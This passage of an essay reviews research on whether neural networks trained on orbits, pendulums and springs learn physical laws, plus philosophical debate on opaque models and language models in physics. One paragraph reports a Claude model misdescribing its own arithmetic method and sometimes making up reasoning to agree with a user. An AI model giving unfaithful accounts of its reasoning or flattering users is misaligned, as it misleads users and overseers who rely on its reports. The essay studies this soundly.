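The two methods give different predictions once the situation changes. If the star lost half its mass, the force would halve at once. Newton's rule would still work with the new mass, but the old ellipse would be wrong. If a second heavy planet came near, Newton's rule would add another force, while no fixed ellipse would fit. Scientists often want predictions for new situations. For example, MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* mentions models that predict the properties of chemical compounds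 nobody has made.

### Forces that weren't Newton's

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits could use Newton's law for a related task. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to continue each system's list of positions. They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values and gave each value its own embedding, as a language model does with words.

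The network predicted held-out systems with R² above 0.9999. A planet moves so little between observations that guessing "no movement" also scores about 0.998, so the errors are a better guide to the network's accuracy. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of the no-movement guess one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet, continuing its training on this new task with few examples. They reasoned that a network whose predictions rest on Newtonian mechanics should learn the task quickly and correctly predict the forces it had not been given. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points. The network's predictions at the other points were poor, often in both size and direction.

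Next they fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then took five random samples of 1,000 outputs from the network and used PySR to search for a formula that fitted each sample.

| Sample | Formula, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
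| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that averages the two most similar known cases. PySR recovered Newton's law from that method's outputs in all five samples, so PySR's search worked.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and a simpler reading is that its outputs follow no short law. PySR always returns some formula, and when none fits well, a different sample can easily produce a different formula.

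The comparison was also uneven. In these simulations a planet's mass has practically no effect on its path, so the network couldn't infer the mass from the positions, while the simple method received it directly. The researchers partly compensated by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Two other results avoid the problem. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses, and the outputs were still poor. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do depend on both masses. This time the formula was m₁/exp(r), which falls with distance but is not Newton's law.

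They gave a similar task to three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from each of five solar systems and the force at ten of them. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the Sun but didn't identify the numbers as forces. In the printed example, one value is 0.0000291 at a distance of 27.0. Anyone who suspected an inverse-square law could calculate from this single value that the force at the last position, 25.6 from the Sun, is 0.0000323. Most of the models' answers were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were simpler than the transformer's but also wrong. All three models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the test is weak evidence about current language models.

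A network may learn only as much as its training task requires. Vafa and colleagues found a clear example in networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The networks almost always continued with a legal move. When the researchers fine-tuned one to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one.

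### When a network computes forces and when it fits ellipses

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the failure came from how Vafa's group set up the transformer. Each of the 7,000 coordinate values has a separate embedding, so the network starts with no information about which values are close together in space. In the trained network that Vafa's group released, the best linear probe recovered the coordinates from the embeddings with an R² of only 0.86, and the recovered points of a circular orbit were blurred. With distances this inaccurate, the network could hardly compute a force that depends on them.

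Liu's group made three changes, which they describe as inductive biases:

- They gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions start out similar.
- They added random noise to the past positions during training. Without it, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away.
- They limited how many past positions the network could see. Newton's rule needs two.

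They trained on simulated single planets, each with 100 positions, and used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities. The first was the size and components of the force. The second was the ellipse's length, its width and a vector giving its direction and elongation.

| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

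Between these extremes, the force became steadily harder to read and the ellipse easier as the network was given more positions. Predictions also improved with more positions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which affects a curve fitted to many points less than a force calculated from two.

These results support the main point of Vafa's group, that a network can predict accurately without containing Newton's law. After the first two changes the transformer predicted well, but it represented the ellipse best. The force was clearest in the network that predicted worse, and only after the researchers had used their knowledge of Newtonian mechanics to choose the number two. Their restriction is still much weaker than that of Lemos and colleagues, who built two of Newton's laws of motion into their network. The results also show that an ordinary transformer can represent gravitational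 forces.

Liu's group didn't repeat the fine-tuning, so their result doesn't show that the restricted network would have passed the original test. The star's pull was the same in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and the network never had to learn the effect of mass. The researchers speculate that a network that computes forces would predict situations far outside its training data, but they didn't test this either.

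There is also reason to doubt that the network uses the force as Newton's rule does. The researchers used probes to read the force from the network, but didn't delete or change it to see whether the predictions changed. For their most elongated small orbits, the rule breaks down at the time step of 0.2. The planet comes within 0.1 of the star, where the force is 100, so the last term in the rule equals 4, although the orbit is only 1 unit long. To predict such an orbit, a network has to do more than one force calculation per step.

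### Good predictions with the wrong energy

Energy offers another test, because a network can predict positions well while the energy of the predicted motion slowly changes. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, to simulate a thrown ball, a pendulum and a weight on a spring. They also trained another network to learn an energy, and nudged each simulation to keep that energy constant.

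| System | Mean squared error | Energy variation, true motion | Energy variation, generated motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrown ball | 0.0018 | 0.000015 | 0.11 |
| Pendulum | 0.00034 | 0.00000063 | 0.023 |
| Spring | 0.0064 | 0.0000011 | 0.025 |

Bukowski and colleagues emphasise that the energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times more in the generated motion than in the true motion. These ratios exaggerate the problem. Energy is constant in the true motion, so the variation computed there is only rounding error, and more precise arithmetic would make the ratios even larger. The range of energies in the data is a better basis for comparison. For the pendulum that range is about 14, so a variation of 0.023 is less than 0.2 per cent of it. However, each training trajectory lasted only one second, about half a swing, and such errors can add up over longer simulations.

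Their experiment on learning a conserved quantity is a stronger reason for caution. A network received states and had to output a number that hardly changed from one time step to the next but differed between trajectories. The output had almost no relation to the energy for the pendulum and the spring (R² below 0.001), and R² was 0.71 for the ball. When the researchers added a small term that rewarded agreement with the true energy at the start of each trajectory, R² rose to at least 0.996 for all three, but the network had not discovered the energy, because the added term supplied it.

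A low R² doesn't prove that the first network learned something false. It may have learned a complicated function of the energy that doesn't correlate with the energy itself or, for the ball, the horizontal velocity. But the loss had a weakness because it compared only neighbouring time steps, 0.005 seconds apart. Over one step, the position of the weight on the spring changes by at most 1.6 per cent of its largest value. The square of this fraction is less than 0.0003, so even a quantity that isn't conserved at all can have a very low loss. The researchers trained only one network for each condition, so it is unclear how much the results depend on chance.

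Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* that generated trajectories can each look plausible while the overall distribution of a quantity such as energy is wrong. This can happen with kinetic energy because it depends on the square of the velocity. Random velocity errors that average to zero still raise the average kinetic energy, even if they are too small to notice in any one trajectory.

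Some networks fail more visibly as soon as inputs fall outside the training range. *PHDME* (2026) compares its own method with a neural ODE, the type of network that Doshi used to learn motion. The neural ODE closely matched the waves it had trained on, including their timing and height, but failed for new starting conditions.

### Do separately trained networks reach the same theory?

If the data determined the law, networks that start from different random weights should learn the same law. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) tested this in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* with an architecture that could express more than one textbook theory. For each physical system, a network learns a function S of position x and velocity y. A final layer, shared by all the systems, predicts the acceleration as a weighted sum of 172 terms, most of them built from the derivatives of S.

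Two of the theories available to the network are long-established alternatives that make the same predictions. For a weight on a spring, S can be the energy, ½y² + ½x², and the acceleration is then −∂S/∂x = −x. S can also be the Lagrangian, the kinetic minus the potential energy, which is ½y² − ½x². The acceleration is then ∂S/∂x divided by ∂²S/∂y², which is −x/1 = −x.

The researchers trained 50 networks on each of four simple systems. The weights of the 172 terms differed greatly from network to network. A single network trained on the spring spread its answer over about 42 of them, although one would have been enough. The researchers therefore reduced the terms in each network to the one combination that varied most. This combination was strongly correlated across most of the networks, and they conclude from this that the networks agree.

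But their appendix reports that for these four systems the combination is mainly the true acceleration. Any two networks that predict the acceleration correctly will agree on that, whatever theory they use. The correlation therefore confirms that the predictions match, which the low errors had already shown.

In a larger experiment, the researchers trained 1,000 networks on the spring, then added a pendulum, a one-dimensional version of gravity, a spring obeying special relativity and two invented systems, one after another. Some networks that had fitted the spring well failed when the pendulum was added, and others failed at gravity or the relativistic spring. Accuracy on the earlier systems therefore did not guarantee that a network's theory would work for the next. A few networks that had failed early recovered once they had more systems to learn from.

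With only the spring and the pendulum, more than 90 per cent of the networks learned a function that resembled the energy. They began to shift towards the Lagrangian when gravity was added. Fu and colleagues suggest that the Lagrangian may be the only correct theory among those the network can express. They also give a simpler explanation, which is that their data consist of positions and velocities. To get the acceleration from the energy in the relativistic systems, a network would need momenta, which are no longer proportional to velocities. The choice of coordinates therefore ruled out the energy-based theory for those systems. This doesn't explain why the shift began with gravity, where the energy still works in these coordinates.

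All 1,000 networks had the same design and the same 172 candidate terms, and differed only in their random starting weights. Training was much less stable in early trials with other designs, so it remains unknown whether a network with a different set of terms would also converge to the Lagrangian.

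## When does a pattern found by a network count as knowledge?

On the usual view, people know something only if it is true and they have good reason to believe it, so a lucky guess is not knowledge. A network's accuracy on held-out data is a reason to trust its next prediction of the same kind, but only a weak reason to believe a law. People can inspect the network's weights but usually can't say what rule they implement. Philosophers call such a network opaque, and they disagree about how much this limits what scientists can learn from it.

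### Where an idea comes from

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that a network's opacity often does no harm. The argument relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they give reasons for believing them. If a network only suggests an idea, nobody has to know how the network works. Opacity becomes a problem when scientists treat the output as the finding, because the reasons for it then lie inside the network.

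One of Duede's examples is the knot theorem, whose proof doesn't depend on the network. The mathematicians used saliency to pick out three inputs, which a critic could call interpreting the network, but Duede answers that this only saved time, since they could have tried combinations of inputs instead. This is right for the knots, because there are 680 ways to choose three of 17 inputs, and training 680 small networks is feasible. Trying every combination would not have worked for the elliptic-curve networks, whose 1,229 inputs give about 309 million sets of three. Duede's main point still holds, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the mathematicians found the right inputs.

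In the other example, earthquake researchers divided the ground into small cells and trained a network to predict which cells would have aftershocks. Given one cell with an aftershock and one without, the network gave the higher score to the one with the aftershock 85 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the best existing theory and 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities. Three measures of stress that geophysicists had not considered relevant explained nearly all the variation in the predictions.

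Duede concludes that an opaque network led to a better theory, which geophysicists can justify in the normal way. However, a quantity that matches the network's predictions also matches its mistakes, so researchers begin to justify the theory only when they compare the quantity with real aftershocks. The high score also didn't require a deep network, since Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched it in 2019 using a formula with two adjustable numbers.

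### Evidence from outside the network

Sometimes the output is itself the result scientists want, as when a network predicts the shape of a protein. Biologists can check a predicted shape by experiment, so Duede seems too strict in thinking that, for now, only access to the network's logic could fully justify such outputs.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan asks whether scientists who use opaque models are giving up understanding for some other benefit. Sullivan's answer, as restated in later work, is that opacity need not prevent understanding, and that the larger obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it models.

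The spring with very slight friction supports this view. Someone could read a network's weights perfectly, find x² + p², and still be wrong to conclude that the spring conserves it. Longer recordings of the spring would reveal the error, but further study of the weights would not.

The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits is a harder case for Sullivan's view. Its accuracy was good evidence linking it to the motion it was meant to predict, but did not explain why planets move as they do. To get an explanation from the network, someone would have to find out what it calculates. Sullivan's view allows for this, because it treats the higher-level features that a model relies on as important and only the finer details as dispensable. Attribution and probes are attempts to find such features.

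Philosophers also disagree about what kind of model a trained network is. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan compares networks to highly idealised toy models, such as the frictionless spring, which can teach scientists something despite differing greatly from the real system. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, instead treats them as phenomenological models, which, like Kepler's ellipse, describe a regularity without giving its cause. Jensen's comparison suits the orbit networks better, since the most accurate ones that Liu's group trained represented the ellipse more clearly than the force.

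### Using an insight without the machine

Krenn and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, argue that scientists would not be satisfied with a machine that always predicted correctly but that nobody could follow, however useful it was. They prefer Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks's account of understanding to the philosopher Carl Hempel's view that it is merely a psychological by-product of science. In de Regt and Dieks's account, people understand a phenomenon if they can see the typical consequences of a theory about it without calculating them exactly. For example, someone who understands gravity can tell that a planet on a circular orbit will move outwards if its star suddenly loses mass, because the pull weakens while the planet keeps its speed.

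This suggests a practical test of whether people can still use an insight without the machine. The dark-matter formula passes because people can see from it which neighbouring clumps matter. Before simplification, the symbolic regression program MorphingNet typically produces long formulas, which fail the test even though people can read every symbol.

Krenn and colleagues also ask when an AI itself could be said to understand. One of their conditions is that it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) points out that an AI may not need to understand anything itself to help people understand. Murmurations are an example, since He and colleagues found them by plotting simple averages.

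People can sometimes learn from a network without a formula. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes how Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters solve puzzles based on concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. The players got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas, though it was hard to tell how completely. They could use what they had learned without the program, so they pass the practical test at least in part. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists usually want more than the ability to use an idea, because they have to explain their methods to colleagues.

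Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, thinks computers will probably soon find solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. According to Newsroom America, he calls this the "dystopia of future science" but thinks other tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

*AI's black box problem* (Malone, 2026), an article in the magazine Physics World, raises the same worry about "discoveries without understanding". David Sutherland of the University of Glasgow, one of the physicists interviewed, considers reproducing a result more important than interpreting the model. Reproducing a result helps rule out accidents of a single training run but may not reveal what the result means. At the Large Hadron Collider, for example, the ATLAS collaboration uses networks that learn what ordinary collisions look like and flag unusual ones. A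 search reported in 2024 found no significant deviation from established theory. If a future search finds one, repeating it could confirm that the collisions are unusual without showing whether a new particle or a faulty detector caused them.

### Proofs and physical laws

Once a mathematical statement is proved, it doesn't matter where the idea came from. The knot theorem holds for every hyperbolic knot, including those that no computer has examined. An exact check can also establish a single result regardless of its source. On his blog, 4 gravitons, von Hippel calls the nine-loop amplitude "particularly easy to verify" but warns that other problems may not be. He advised Anthropic to contact the scientists involved before attempting those, partly to have a plan for checking the answer.

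Without a proof or an exact check, mathematicians, much like physicists, can't be sure that a pattern that fits the data holds in general. Juhász and Lackenby's first conjecture fitted the data but was false, and Cai and colleagues' unproved formulas for amplitude coefficients could still fail at nine loops.

Nobody can prove a physical law the way mathematicians prove a theorem, because the law also covers situations that nobody has measured. Newton's law of gravity had succeeded for more than 150 years when astronomers noticed that Mercury's orbit turns about 0.012 degrees per century faster than the law predicts. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the difference. Astronomers could recognise such a small discrepancy as a problem because Newton's law gave a definite prediction for Mercury, with no constants left to adjust for that planet alone.

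A readable formula is therefore more useful for justification in physics than Duede's distinction suggests. Physicists can use it to predict what should happen far from the original data, then test that prediction. Testing a network's predictions there is less informative, because a failure may only reflect bad extrapolation. A formula also lets physicists check whether a new law agrees with established ones, such as conservation of energy.

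### When language models do the work

Language models can write a formula directly, so nobody has to extract it from the weights. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) gives an example from the scattering of gluons. Physicists had long assumed that certain scattering amplitudes were zero in the simplest approximation, which has no loops. OpenAI and a group of physicists showed that they aren't zero for some special arrangements of the momenta. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 conjectured the formula for these amplitudes, and another of the company's models proved it.

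Physicists can read the formula and check the proof without knowing anything about the models' weights or how the models worked. In *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like* (2026), on the 4 gravitons blog, von Hippel writes that the paper and press release leave most of his questions unanswered. Knowing how the models worked would help people judge what such models can do.

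A language model can write out its result, so researchers don't have to extract it from a network that outputs only numbers. But the written result doesn't show how the model arrived at it, and the model's own account may be wrong. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one of two papers covered in Waters's *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* (2025), traces how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the sum while another works out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model for its method, however, it described the school method of carrying the one. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* adds that Claude sometimes makes up reasoning to agree with a user.

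A model's false account of how it found a result does no harm if the result comes with a valid proof. A false account matters more for a proposed physical law, because scientists might take the model's stated reasons as evidence. A network trained directly on measurements is as hard to understand as before, unless a language model can interpret it. PatternMiner tried this approach, with mixed results.

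Checking results may become harder than finding them. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports on a test by the physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues, who collected unpublished research problems that each take a leading physicist about a day. In September 2026 the best models solved about 60 per cent of them. By the time the set was complete, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent. The physicists already knew the answers to these problems. At the same success rate on new problems, at least one answer in ten would be wrong, and somebody would have to find out which. Malone asks how physicists will train future experts if AI does the work that used to train them. Without such experts, fewer people could check the answers.

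### Learning from a model by reading it

Some AI safety researchers have proposed extracting knowledge from networks as an alternative to building agents, which are AI systems that take actions in the world. They worry that an agent with the wrong aims could do great harm. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes an approach favoured by Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Developers would train a model only to predict data. People would then use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and decide for themselves what to do with that knowledge.

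Olah uses the term "microscope AI" for giving people access to the knowledge inside a network. Hubinger's example is Google Translate, which is useful for the translations it outputs. A microscope version would instead let people learn what it knows about language. Lemos and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they extracted a law of gravity from a network trained on solar system data.

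The proposal requires tools that translate a whole network into code people can understand. Olah accepts that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but thinks that enough effort could make it readable and faithful to the network. Researchers are still far from this. Wu and colleagues' explanation of even small networks that combine permutations was complete enough to prove high accuracy for fewer than half of them. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) acknowledges progress, such as finding the attention heads responsible for particular behaviours, but states that people still don't understand how modern language models work inside.

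The network must also contain something worth finding. Even a perfect decoding of the orbit transformer might have revealed no law of gravity. Olah compares a network to a telescope, through which people see the stars but also any scratches on the lens. In a new field, people may not know which of the network's features reflect the world and which are artifacts of the network. Sullivan's link uncertainty would remain even if the decoding tools worked perfectly, so people would still need experiments.

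A common objection is that companies will build agents anyway because they are more useful. Olah largely agrees, but in 2019 he hoped that better tools or a change in AI researchers' priorities might make microscopes more attractive. So far, events have supported the objection. The nine-loop calculation and PatternMiner both relied on language models that wrote and ran code, and people learned from the models' outputs, not their weights.

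The concepts inside a network may also become harder for people to understand as networks improve. Olah expects them to get clearer until models reach roughly human ability, and then to stay precise but become alien. Hubinger thinks this loss of clarity might not occur if AI systems helped people interpret the concepts. Kim's experiment with grandmasters is somewhat encouraging, because the players learned something from AlphaZero even though it plays chess far better than any person.

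Biologists and interpretability researchers are now trying the scientific part of the proposal. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes work on Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, and suggests that such models may contain ideas beyond current human understanding. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has an interest in this being true. *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope* presents similar work at Georgia Tech, based on a method called ProtoMech. These projects could produce new biological knowledge without making AI safer in the way Olah intended. That would require developers to use microscopes instead of agents, but these researchers are using microscopes while others continue to build agents.
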